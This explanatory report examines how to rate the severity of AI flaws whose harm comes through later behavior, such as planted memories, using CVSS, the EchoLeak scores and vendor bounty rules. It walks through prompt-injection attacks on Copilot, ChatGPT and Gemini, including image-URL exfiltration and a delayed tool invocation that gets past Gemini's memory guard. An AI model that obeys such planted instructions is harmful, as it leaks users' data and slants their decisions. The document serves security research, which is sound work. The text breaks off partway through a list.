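# Rating the severity of AI flaws whose harm comes through later model behavior

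## Flaws that do their damage later

Software companies, governments and security researchers rate flaws in computer systems by how much harm they can do. AI systems need these ratings too, but some AI flaws are awkward to rate because they do no harm at the moment someone introduces or exploits them. They change a fraction of the system's later decisions, over weeks or months.

Two flaws in one AI assistant show the contrast. The assistant works for a company's chief financial officer (CFO). It reads the CFO's email and files, answers questions, and keeps facts from one conversation to the next. One flaw makes the assistant follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email. When it processes the email, it gathers the CFO's files and sends them to the attacker, and the damage is complete once the data has left. According to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters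 up to $30K*, Google pays researchers to report a very similar problem, in which hidden text makes an AI product summarize someone's email and send the summary to the attacker's account.

The other flaw comes from a scenario that Microsoft (2026) published. A company's CFO clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. The button's link opens the assistant with a prefilled request that includes an instruction to remember Relecloud, a fictitious company, as the best cloud provider for large investments. The assistant saves this as a fact. Weeks later, the CFO asks it to compare cloud vendors. It strongly recommends Relecloud, and the company commits millions to a multi-year contract.

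Relecloud is invented, but real companies use the technique. Over 60 days of reviewing AI-related links in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies promoting themselves. The researchers counted attempts, whether or not they worked. The prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behavior others had reported earlier.

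Here, a flaw is a property of an AI system, its data or its training that can lead to harm, whether or not an attacker is involved. The term is broader than the security profession's "vulnerability" because it includes a developer's mistakes. The file theft is a direct-impact flaw because exploiting it is itself the damage. The Relecloud entry is a behavioral flaw because its damage comes through the model's later decisions. It is a planted memory, which is false information or an instruction that an attacker gets an assistant to store and use in later sessions.

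A flaw that does its damage later can cause the same kind of loss as one that does it immediately; the difference is in how the damage happens. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes a planted memory that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The data is stolen only when the assistant later exports a file. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same email can cause either immediate or later damage. The email falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a particular address. An assistant without memory may leak one invoice, while an assistant with memory may store the "preference" and leak every invoice from then on.

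### How text turns into behavior

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this in training, when a computer runs it on a vast set of examples and adjusts its internal numbers until its output improves. Errors in the examples, or in how the developer scores the output, can become recurring flaws in the finished model's behavior. Researchers define poisoning as corrupting the data that a model learns from, or looks things up in, so that its behavior changes.

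An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are software functions for tasks like reading email or changing a calendar. The model picks an action, the tool carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model picks the next action.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and on its own it carries nothing over from one conversation to another. To make up for this, agent memory software saves facts, preferences and instructions, searches them when a new task begins, and gives the model whatever looks relevant along with the user's request. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for instance, displays its memory as a list of saved facts, which the user can delete.

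Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. It works because the user's request, a web page and an old memory all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts carry the user's authority. Memory makes this worse. Microsoft warns that once an injected instruction is stored, the assistant treats it as a legitimate user preference.

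### Severity, risk and repair priority

Severity is how bad a flaw's consequences are. Risk is severity combined with how likely the harm is in a given setting. Suppose the Relecloud entry is in both the CFO's assistant and the assistant of a student who will never buy cloud services. The worst harm the entry could cause is the same in both, but the risk to the student is close to zero.

People who rate flaws professionally distinguish severity from risk. The standard scale for software vulnerabilities, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), runs from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database, says that CVSS measures severity and "is not a measure of risk". Current versions of CVSS label scores up to 3.9 Low, from 4.0 Medium, from 7.0 High and from 9.0 Critical.

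Some definitions of severity include the setting, however. In *Beyond CVSS*, written for the bug bounty company Intigriti, Barlow (2026) imagines a bank and an entertainment app with the same vulnerability and the same CVSS score, and concludes that the severity would be completely different for each. Because each rating scheme defines severity slightly differently, two ratings of one flaw can disagree without either rater having made an error.

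Repair priority is a flaw's place in the queue for fixing. It draws on severity and risk, and also on practical facts such as whether criminals already use the flaw. A moderately severe flaw under active attack may deserve a fix before a worse one that nobody has exploited. In June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), ordered federal agencies to work this way: quick repair for high-risk vulnerabilities, deferral for lower-risk ones. Four criteria set the urgency, in ExecutiveGov's summary:

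- whether the affected system is publicly exposed
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited
- whether an attacker can fully automate the exploitation
- how much control the attacker would gain

Only the last of these is about severity. The order also has effects beyond the agencies. FedRAMP (2026), the US program that approves cloud services for government use, set December 7, 2026 as the deadline for adopting matching rules.

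Ratings also determine how much outside researchers earn through bug bounties, the programs many companies run to pay for reports of flaws. Barlow describes the traditional arrangement as a table that sets one sum for a Critical finding and another for a High one. Google's program for AI products sets its rewards by the kind of harm and the importance of the product. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the top reward is $20,000, for an attack that modifies a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as the Gemini apps. The same attack on a standard product earns up to $15,000. The program also covers lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment.

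Since September 11, 2026, EU law has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report later. A vulnerability becomes reportable when it is actively exploited, but someone has to judge whether an incident is severe. TechTarget describes severe incidents as including those that compromise sensitive data or introduce malicious code into a product.

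AI laboratories must also decide whether to release a model at all. Several publish safety frameworks with risk tiers, which are levels of danger that trigger required safeguards. A flaw found before release can affect the release decision, but no user has encountered it yet, so there is no record of harm to consult.

### What makes behavioral flaws hard to rate

These flaws are hard to rate because the harm is delayed. Pulipaka and colleagues describe three steps that must happen before a planted memory hurts anyone: the assistant stores it, a later search retrieves it, and the model acts on it. In the Relecloud scenario, weeks pass between the click and the contract, so anyone rating the flaw on the day of the click has no damage to assess. The problem also doesn't reliably go away with time. Yang and colleagues planted a single piece of text and then ran agents through series of up to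 60 tasks. The text lost influence over time in four of the five memory systems they tested, but in the fifth, Letta, it still influenced about 15 percent of tasks more than 30 tasks later.

The effect also appears only some of the time. In the simplest version of their experiment, Yang and colleagues added an attacker's text to a single tool result in the first task of a series, then let the agent continue with ordinary office, travel, banking or workplace-chat tasks. They first used text they had not tuned for the purpose. In four of the five memory systems, the model did what the attacker wanted in just under a quarter of the later tasks for which memory had retrieved the text. In the fifth, Mem0, it did so in about 14 percent of them.

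A flaw's effect rate is the share of relevant decisions in which it changes what the model does, so it depends heavily on which decisions count as relevant. With the memory system Graphiti, the planted text came up in 33.4 percent of later tasks, and the model acted on it in 23.2 percent of those, or 7.8 percent of all later tasks. With A-MEM, the model acted on retrieved text at almost the same rate, 23.4 percent, but the text came up in 89.8 percent of tasks, so the model acted on it in 21 percent of all later tasks. A rater who reports "about 23 percent" for both systems correctly describes how the model responds to retrieved text but misses a nearly threefold difference in how often users would be affected.

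An attacker can also raise the rate. When the researchers had another model refine the wording, Letta's rate per retrieval rose from 23.6 to 64.1 percent. Whether a report qualifies for payment can depend on the rate. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bounty for harms that may fall outside the definition of a security vulnerability. It requires a prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent to be reproducible at least half the time.

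The harm depends heavily on what people later ask the agent to do. The Relecloud entry has no effect while the CFO is drafting emails. When Yang and colleagues mixed the four kinds of work in one series, text aimed at one kind influenced the others less often, and in one memory system they observed no influence on the others. Test design matters for the same reason. Pulipaka and colleagues report the attacker's intended behavior in 41.0 to 73.9 percent of their conversational tests, counting all three steps, compared with Yang and colleagues' 8 to 21 percent of later tasks for untuned text. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because Pulipaka and colleagues optimized their attack text and designed the later conversations to find out whether the planted memory would show. Neither range measures how often a real user's questions would touch the subject of the planted memory.

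That requires another quantity, exposure, which is the number of relevant decisions made while the flaw is present. A CFO may choose a cloud provider once in several years, while an assistant at a travel agency may recommend hotels all day. An estimate of expected harm starts with the effect rate and exposure.

Victims may never notice the harm, because a slanted recommendation looks like any other and Relecloud might be a respectable company. Microsoft points out that users may not realize that someone has tampered with their assistant, and that even suspicious users would not know how to check or repair it. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a behavioral flaw is mild. The assistant may also keep doing its job well. When Yang and colleagues planted text in memories that already held about 50 earlier conversations, the agents' success at ordinary tasks stayed largely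 intact, so a company watching for a drop in performance would have seen little sign of the tampering.

Tracing a known harm back to the flaw is a separate problem. Suppose the CFO's company discovers that it has overpaid. By then the blog post is no longer in the conversation, and only the saved fact connects it to the overpayment. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this situation by removing the malicious document before the later conversation began, so that the attack could work only through memory. Even finding the saved fact would not prove that it caused the overpayment, because the assistant might have recommended Relecloud anyway, or the CFO might have chosen it even if the assistant had advised against it. Stolen files may leave a record of the transfer, but to trace the effect of biased advice, an investigator has to work out what would have happened without it, and for a single decision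 that may be unknowable.

Repair is often incomplete. An agent that acts on a planted instruction may write an account of what it did into memory, and that account can contain the instruction. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five memory systems. With A-MEM and untuned text, about 40 percent of the tasks in which the planted text resurfaced involved a copy, either alone or alongside the original, so deleting only the original entry would have left the instruction in memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that existing defenses against prompt injection only partly protect against planted memories. Deleting entries also doesn't cancel a contract that the company has already signed. Flaws from training are even harder to repair, because removing a bad document from the training data doesn't change a model that has already learned from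 it. The developer has to train the model again, or train it further and then test whether the behavior is gone.

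## How CVSS scores a prompt injection: the EchoLeak case

In June 2025 Microsoft published a CVSS score for EchoLeak, a prompt injection that could make its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, disclose a company's data. EchoLeak is a direct-impact flaw, and CVSS handles it fairly well. If the attacker's text had made Copilot slant its later summaries instead of disclose data, EchoLeak would have been a behavioral flaw, and a CVSS rater would have had nowhere to record how often or when the summaries changed.

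### How a rater arrives at a score

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) contains the rules for the current version. FIRST is a US nonprofit that owns the standard and supports security incident response teams. Raters answer multiple-choice questions, which FIRST calls metrics, about the flaw, and their answers determine the score. The list of answers is called the flaw's vector.

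Every score needs eleven base metrics, which describe the flaw itself, regardless of who owns the affected system or whether anyone is attacking it. Five cover how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw:

- **Attack vector:** how close the attacker has to be, from anywhere on a network (most severe) to physical contact with the device (least severe).
- **Attack complexity:** whether the attacker has to get around a built-in security mechanism.
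- **Attack requirements:** whether success depends on conditions that the attacker doesn't fully control, such as the exact timing of two processes.
- **Privileges required:** how much access the attacker needs beforehand.
- **User interaction:** whether a victim has to do something, either passively, like viewing a web page, or actively, like dismissing a security warning.

The other six rate the impact in three traditional categories of computer security. Confidentiality concerns who can read information, integrity concerns whether it is trustworthy and true, and availability concerns whether people can use the system. The rater marks each category High, Low or None for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and again for any subsequent system harmed as a result. FIRST treats a database that serves only a smart speaker as part of the speaker, so damage to either counts as damage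 to the vulnerable system.

The distinction between High and Low integrity impact matters for AI flaws. The impact is High if an attacker can change all data, or can change only some data but with a direct, serious consequence for the system. It is Low if the attacker can't control the consequences of a change or can change only a limited amount of data, and the system suffers no direct, serious impact.

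FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains how metric values become a score. The metrics that affect the score allow about 15 million combinations. FIRST's working group sorted these into 270 sets, had experts judge which sets were more severe, and ranked the sets with Elo, the method that ranks chess players from their results. Five members then marked where each severity band should begin, and the group averaged their choices. A CVSS score is therefore a position in a ranking based on expert judgment. It has no unit such as dollars lost or people harmed, and an 8 does not mean twice the harm of a 4.

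Three optional groups of metrics add context. The threat group has one metric, exploit maturity, which records whether attackers already target the flaw or a working demonstration is public. If the rater has no reliable information, the score is calculated as if attacks are happening. The environmental group lets an organization state how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter on its own system, and replace any base answer that is wrong for its network. It also has a Safety value for flaws that could predictably cause at least a major injury. The supplemental group covers matters such as whether attackers can automate the exploit and how hard recovery is, but it doesn't affect the score.

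CVSS scores reflect how likely an attack is, but none of the metrics measures how often a successful attack leads to harm. FIRST defines exploit maturity as the likelihood that someone will attack the vulnerability, and it rates network attacks as more severe partly because more people could carry them out. Its definition of attack complexity explicitly excludes the time and number of attempts an attacker needs.

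FIRST has raters assume the "reasonable worst-case impact across different deployed environments", but also says they should stop at a final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. These rules are easy to follow together when the harm is stolen files, but they conflict when a flaw changes one decision in five, because the worst case is a disastrous decision and the rater can be confident only that some decisions will change.

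### EchoLeak and its two scores

Researchers at Aim Security found that an ordinary-looking email could carry instructions that Copilot would follow. According to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, the attack worked without any action by the victim, but it needed specially designed wording and links. The instructions also had to look harmless to a human reader. Copilot can reach only data the employee has permission to open, but that can include sensitive material.

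The researchers devised the attack in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a post on Norton's user forum. Microsoft reported no exploitation, and customers had nothing to install.

EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalog of vulnerabilities. The copy of the entry at GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, shows two different scores, one from Microsoft and one from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Both use the older CVSS version 3.1, which has no attack requirements metric and rates impact only once. It does have a scope metric, which records whether the harm crosses into something under a different security authority.

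| Metric in version 3.1 | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | None | None |
| User interaction | None | None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Availability | None | None |
| **Score** | **9.3 (Critical)** | **7.5 (High)** |

Microsoft's score dates from June 11, 2025, and the NVD added its own on July 10, according to the change history in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) page from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, still lists the CVSS version 4.0 severity as pending.

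The 1.8-point gap comes from two metrics, scope and integrity. Changing only the scope in the NVD's vector from Unchanged to Changed raises its score from 7.5 to 8.6, and moving integrity from None to Low adds the remaining 0.7. The published vectors don't include the raters' reasons, but the choice of scope depends on whether a rater sees Copilot and the files it reads as one system (Unchanged) or as separate systems (Changed).

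An example in an older CVSS specification favors the NVD's reading. In it, a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all the system files on a computer. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) report in *Narratives Mislead* that the specification rates the scope as Unchanged, because Word and those files fall under the same authority. In version 4.0, FIRST replaced scope with the separate ratings for vulnerable and subsequent systems.

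Despite the disagreement, CVSS suits this flaw. The two raters agree that anyone on the internet could send the email, that the attacker needed no account, and that the confidentiality impact is High. The damage is complete once the data leaves, so a rater can describe the worst case without guessing what anyone will do later.

A base score is a poor guide to risk, even for data theft, as another Copilot flaw shows. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists a vulnerability with the same base answers from Microsoft as EchoLeak and the same score of 9.3. Both scores fall to 8.1 after version 3.1's adjustments for the lack of known exploit code and the existence of an official fix. The separate Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates daily the probability that someone will observe exploitation within 30 days. Its estimate was about 7.2 percent for EchoLeak in November 2026 and about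 0.5 percent for the other flaw on STAR Labs' page. Estimates from different dates are only loosely comparable, but a fourteenfold difference is large for two flaws with identical CVSS scores.

### The same attack with a delayed effect

The delivery method doesn't determine whether a flaw is direct-impact or behavioral. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes a flaw that Microsoft fixed in 2026. When the victim clicks a link, Copilot may treat the text in the link as an instruction, then search for data and send it out. The Relecloud attack also starts with a prefilled link, but that link plants a false preference instead of stealing data.

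A similar change can turn EchoLeak into a behavioral flaw. Suppose the email reaches Copilot in the same way but contains a hidden instruction to play down one supplier's problems whenever Copilot summarizes reports. Copilot stores the instruction and follows it in some later summaries, but no data leaves the company.

The attacker still needs no account and can still write from anywhere, so most of the exploitability answers stay the same. Confidentiality impact falls from High to None. Availability impact remains None, because Copilot keeps working. Integrity is now the only impact left, and the score depends on how the rater reads it. Version 3.1's formula gives these results:

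| How the rater reads the slanted summaries | Integrity | Scope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited change, and the victim must first ask for a summary | Low | Unchanged | 4.3 (Medium) |
| Limited change, no user interaction counted | Low | Unchanged | 5.3 (Medium) |
| Limited change that also affects something outside Copilot | Low | Changed | 5.8 (Medium) |
| Change with serious consequences | High | Unchanged | 7.5 (High) |
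| Serious consequences that also reach outside Copilot | High | Changed | 8.6 (High) |

A rater could defend any of these scores, which differ by up to 4.3 points. Each vector is the same whether Copilot slants 1 percent of its summaries or 90 percent, and whether the slant appears tomorrow or in six months.

Version 4.0 has a few metrics that come close to capturing how often the injected instruction takes effect. A rater could mark attack requirements as Present, since FIRST uses that value for attacks that may need several launches before they succeed. But the metric has only two values, so an effect rate of 60 percent would get the same rating as one of 6 percent. It also describes how hard it is to make an attack work. Here the attack has worked as soon as Copilot stores the instruction, though the number of later summaries it affects varies.

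The supplemental recovery metric covers restoring services after an attack, but a slanted assistant never goes out of service. CVSS also has no metric for exposure, and FIRST lists the number of affected customers and monetary losses among the factors outside CVSS.

Yang and colleagues measured a nearly threefold difference between two memory systems. This difference would not show up in a CVSS score, because a rater could reasonably give both systems the same vector.

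### How much of the harm CVSS can hold

CVSS has a good defense against this criticism. FIRST defines integrity as the trustworthiness and veracity of information, so a slanted summary is an integrity loss. Version 4.0 also covers harm to other systems. If a planted memory makes an agent forward invoices to a criminal or corrupt a customer database, the rater can record a High impact on a subsequent system. The specification includes human safety among these impacts, and a hospital whose assistant summarizes patient records can use the Safety value.

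The defense works well for agents that act on other software, but much less well when the assistant only gives advice and a person decides. In the Relecloud scenario, the CFO reads a recommendation and signs a bad contract, but nothing outside the assistant malfunctions. The Safety value doesn't apply because it requires at least a major injury, and the standard doesn't cover the millions of dollars at stake. The rater is left with one false entry in the assistant's memory and could easily mark it as Low integrity impact.

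Defenders of CVSS can also point out that it measures severity, while delay, effect rate and exposure are part of risk. FIRST considers a score that includes threat and environmental metrics "much closer" to risk than a base score. They are right about exposure, which depends on who uses the assistant and for what. They are mostly right about delay too, since a bad contract costs the same whenever the CFO signs it, although a longer delay gives the company more time to find the false entry.

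Effect rate is harder to leave to risk assessment. It depends partly on users' tasks, but also on the wording of the planted text and the design of the memory software. Those last two are features of the flaw and the product, which base metrics are supposed to describe. The environmental metrics can't record effect rate either. They let an organization specify how much integrity matters on a given system, but not how often the flaw has an effect, such as in one summary out of ten.

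Adding context is also hard in practice. The NVD assesses only base metrics and leaves the threat and environmental ones to others. A company running vulnerable software on its own servers can fill them in because it knows its network. With a hosted service like Copilot, the information is split between the vendor, who knows how the memory works, and the customer, who knows which decisions depend on it.

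FIRST lets industries extend CVSS with their own metrics as long as they keep the official ones intact. The user guide mentions privacy and the automotive sector as examples. An extension could include an effect-rate metric, but the official score would stay the same. OWASP, a software security organization, is developing a separate scoring system for AI agents, AIVSS, to address the problem.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, defend CVSS in another way. Bahar and Wazan (2024) had found that CVSS 3.1 metrics vary too little across individual attacks on language models to tell the attacks apart. Nagaraja and Bahsi respond that the problem is scoring each attack in isolation, and argue that CVSS becomes informative when raters score whole sequences of steps.

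Their example is a healthcare assistant. They draw a tree with an attacker's goal at the top, such as manipulating clinical guidance, and the steps that lead to it below. They answer the CVSS exploitability questions for each step, then use the tree's logic to combine the answers into a score for the whole path. The goal determines the severity of the harm.

The method can represent a planted memory better than a single CVSS score can, because it can treat storing the instruction and acting on it as separate steps. But its users have to describe the harm for each goal themselves, and they use CVSS mainly to estimate how feasible each path is. Feasibility also differs from effect rate, since an attack can be easy to carry out and still change few decisions.

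### How consistently raters apply the scale

In their review *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) rated 52 threats to systems built on language models, using both CVSS 3.1 and OWASP's Risk Rating, an older general-purpose method. For each threat, they devised one attack scenario and assumed the system was vulnerable to it. They rated technical impact but not business consequences.

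The two methods gave different severity labels to 23 of the 52 threats. OWASP's label was higher in 17 and lower in 6. Six threats were rated Critical under OWASP's method and none under CVSS. Since the same team applied both methods to the same scenarios, differences between raters can't explain the gap. The comparison can't show which label is right, and Moia and colleagues acknowledge that the scores reflect their own interpretations.

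Some of the gap arises because the methods use different factors. OWASP's raters score twelve factors from 0 to 9, including the attacker's motive, the chance of detecting the attack and the difficulty of tracing it to a person. Detection and tracing matter for behavioral flaws, whose victims may never notice the harm. But OWASP's method has no factor for effect rate or delay either.

Nine of the 52 threats in the review received the same CVSS vector and a score of 7.6, which also fits what Bahar and Wazan found. Moia and colleagues explain that such repeats mostly involve jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. They rated the integrity impact of jailbreaks as High because a successful attacker can make the model behave as they wish. EchoLeak also let an attacker direct the model's behavior, but Microsoft rated its integrity impact as Low and the NVD rated it as None.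 The attacks are different, but the ratings suggest that raters don't agree on how much integrity a system loses when someone else controls its model.

Companies are considering using severity ratings from language models to sort bug reports. Feng and colleagues had eight models score 240 reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI and machine learning software. The vendor and the researcher had already agreed on a CVSS vector for each report. With the best prompts, the models chose the right severity band 49.6 percent of the time, compared with 39.2 percent for always answering "Medium".

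Most of the models' errors were overestimates of severity. In every setup without extra training, they overrated at least 45 percent of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low-severity reports. Most of the models, such as GPT-4o, were old by 2026, so newer models may well do better.

The study's evidence about published ratings is less likely to become outdated. Feng and colleagues examined four reports that had scores from both Huntr and the NVD, and the scores disagreed on three. In the most extreme case, a website let someone change an account's email address without entering the password. The Huntr score was 8.1 and the NVD's was 3.5. The higher score included a full account takeover, which could follow from the change but had never been claimed by the reporter. Four reports are far too few to estimate how often such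 disagreements happen, but this case shows that scores can differ over whether to count harm that could follow from a flaw.

Feng and colleagues conclude that CVSS doesn't define where a rater should stop following the chain of consequences. This affects only part of the harm from most software flaws, but nearly all the harm from a behavioral flaw, because that harm occurs further along the chain. A rater who stops once the attacker has added one sentence to an assistant's memory will see a minor change to stored data. To count the serious loss from the contract, the rater has to assume that the assistant retrieves the sentence, that the sentence changes the recommendation and that the CFO follows the advice.

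### Whether a model can have a CVE

The NVD adds CVSS scores to published CVE records, so a flaw in an AI model needs a CVE to get a score there. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should almost never have CVEs. As NVIDIA describes CVE policy, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model is a file of numbers that turns inputs into outputs, and it is usually doing what its developer trained it to do when an attacker misuses it.

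NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. The database runs the commands correctly, and the fault is in the application that passed them on. NVIDIA argues that the application around a model should likewise detect malicious input and control who can query the model. To decide whether a model deserves a CVE, NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. A CVE that only records that a model is open to hostile prompts would fail the second test, because every model is open to them.

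EchoLeak supports NVIDIA's position. Its CVE names the product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and classifies the flaw as a form of injection. Microsoft fixed it centrally without asking customers to replace a model. A planted memory would fit the same pattern, since the memory software is part of the application.

The SQL comparison is imperfect because developers can stop SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data, but they can't reliably do this with a language model. Blaming the application makes less sense when its developer couldn't have prevented the attack.

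NVIDIA accepts one exception, for backdoors that an attacker implants by poisoning the training data. Such a backdoor is a specific, reproducible flaw in a specific file, so a CVE may be worthwhile. Even then, NVIDIA thinks checking where data and models come from is often a better answer.

The reasons for this exception apply to some accidents too. Suppose a mistake in training makes one version of a model give biased recommendations. The flaw is specific to that version, and an identifier would tell customers which version to replace, so it passes NVIDIA's second question. It is less clear whether the flaw violates a security property, but that doesn't depend on whether someone caused it on purpose. An exception limited to deliberate poisoning would leave the accidental flaw without a CVE, and therefore without an NVD score, even if the flaw changed more decisions than an attacker's backdoor.

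## False memories in ChatGPT and Gemini, and the rules vendors used to rate them

A vendor can rate a flaw without a CVE or a CVSS score. When a researcher reports a problem, the vendor decides under its own rules whether it is a security matter, how severe it is and whether to pay for the report. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI and Google that false memories could be planted in ChatGPT and Gemini. OpenAI concluded that the flaw wasn't a security vulnerability, and Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low.

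### Two reports on ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory feature in February 2024 and extended it to the Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise plans that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). ChatGPT uses a tool to save facts about the user, and OpenAI's software adds them to the standing instructions the model receives in later conversations.

In May 2024 Rehberger tested whether someone other than the user could get ChatGPT to save a fact. He describes three routes in *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. ChatGPT saved each item on a list in the user's Google Drive document as a separate memory and used the memories in a new conversation. An uploaded image also worked. A web page failed at first, because ChatGPT read the page but refused to save anything from it. Rehberger suspected that OpenAI had quietly added a protection. He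 got past the refusal by pairing the request with another task, which had worked only two or three times when he wrote the post, or by delaying the request until a later message, which he called flaky.

He could also plant dozens of false memories at once, or delete all the real ones. The user's main warning was a "Memory updated" notice above ChatGPT's answer.

OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue", not a security vulnerability. Rehberger wrote that he would like to understand the reasoning, since the attack clearly damages the integrity of the stored memories and affects all future conversations. He has a good case under the CVSS definition of integrity, because an outsider is writing false entries into someone's profile. OpenAI may have taken a view like NVIDIA's, that following the wrong instruction is a problem with the model's behavior rather than a flaw in the product.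 But OpenAI runs the database that holds the entries, and its software could have refused to write to it while the model was reading a stranger's document.

In June 2024 Rehberger sent OpenAI a second report, which added data theft through an old technique. A chat application that displays images from the web requests each one from a server, and the address it requests can contain other text. An attacker who gets the model to display an image from the attacker's server, with the user's words in the address, receives those words. OpenAI had known about the technique since April 2023 and had partly fixed it that December, but only in the web version of ChatGPT. The macOS and Android apps released in 2024 had the same weakness.

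Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes the combined attack. The user visits a malicious website, which plants an instruction in ChatGPT's memory. In every new conversation after that, the macOS app sends the attacker everything the user types and everything ChatGPT replies, by loading an image that can be invisible.

In September 2024, OpenAI released a fix that closed the route by which data left the app. Rehberger noted in his post that websites and documents could still plant memories.

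In both reports, a stranger's text ends up in the user's stored memories, but the planted instructions differ. The June attack is also a behavioral flaw by the definition used here, because nothing leaks until the model obeys the memory in a later conversation. OpenAI fixed part of it despite this delay. The stolen messages arrive on a server, where anyone can read them and confirm the loss, whereas a false belief about the user or a cloud provider leaves no comparable evidence.

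OpenAI had left attackers able to plant false memories in ChatGPT, so they needed only a new way to get data out. The security company Tenable reported one in December 2024. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, an attacker could leave instructions in the comment section of a popular site. If a victim asked ChatGPT to summarize the page, the instructions could add memories and leak existing ones. Tenable rated the flaw Medium and listed no fix when it published. Its timeline shows six requests to OpenAI for a status update between January and mid-March 2025, and no replies.

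Tenable's *HackedGPT* later listed persistence among seven ChatGPT weaknesses and attack techniques. *ZombieAgent*, from another security company, Radware, describes a shared file that wrote an instruction into ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT then carried out the attacker's task, in this case leaking data, before answering each of the user's questions.

### Google's rating of the Gemini attack

Rehberger reported a similar attack on Google's assistant, Gemini, in December 2024 and published it in February 2025. Only paying subscribers had Gemini's memory feature at the time. Google had protected the feature by generally preventing Gemini from using sensitive tools, apparently including the memory tool, while it was processing untrusted text.

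Rehberger got around this by having the user trigger the tool. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a user uploads a document and asks for a summary. Hidden text in the document makes Gemini include in its summary an instruction to save certain facts if the user replies with a common word such as "yes". Gemini then asks a question that invites that reply. When the user answers, Gemini acts as if the user had asked it to save the facts. In the demonstration, it stored that Rehberger was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat.

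Google classified the report as an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google says a security vulnerability needs a fix, while an abuse risk is often inherent to a feature and needs protections against exploitation at scale.

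In a statement to Ars Technica, which Fudzilla quotes, Google said the likelihood was low because the attacker had to trick the user into summarizing a malicious document and then into triggering the hidden instruction. It said the impact was low because Gemini's memory "has a limited impact on a user session". Google added that the attack was not a scalable, specific vector of abuse.

The argument that the attack is unlikely has some merit. Rehberger compares it to phishing and acknowledges that Gemini shows a notice with a link to the saved facts whenever it stores something, so an attentive user could delete the false entry within seconds. But people use assistants to summarize documents that others have sent them, and Rehberger thinks it is probably not hard to get someone to continue a conversation.

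Google's argument about impact is weaker because it is based on the effect on one session. The damage from a false entry adds up over all the sessions in which Gemini uses it.

Rehberger replied that the impact on an individual could still be significant, because stored misinformation might influence later interactions and decisions. He also expected the likelihood to rise as models handle longer texts, where hidden instructions are harder to notice. Google and Rehberger differ partly because he considers harm to an individual, while Google's abuse rules rate a technique by the damage it could do across Google's users. Under those rules, a technique that works on few people can score low even if one of them loses a great deal.

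The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor that collects news about AI and labels the events. Its entry *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* labels the attack an "AI Hazard", meaning it could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. According to the entry, researchers had demonstrated the attack only under controlled conditions. An AI system generates these explanations, and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its official view. The label doesn't contradict Google's rating, because a hazard can be of any severity.

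### A risk assessment that put planted memories last

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) judged the likelihood differently. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, they describe 14 attacks on Gemini-based assistants and rate the risk of each with a method they adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. Most of the attacks begin with a calendar invitation or email that contains hidden instructions. Some have physical effects, such as opening the windows in a user's home.

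Their likelihood score is the average of six factors, each rated from 0 to 3. Most of the attacks, including the planted memory, get nearly the same answers. In the text of the paper these are:

- equipment: an ordinary laptop (3)
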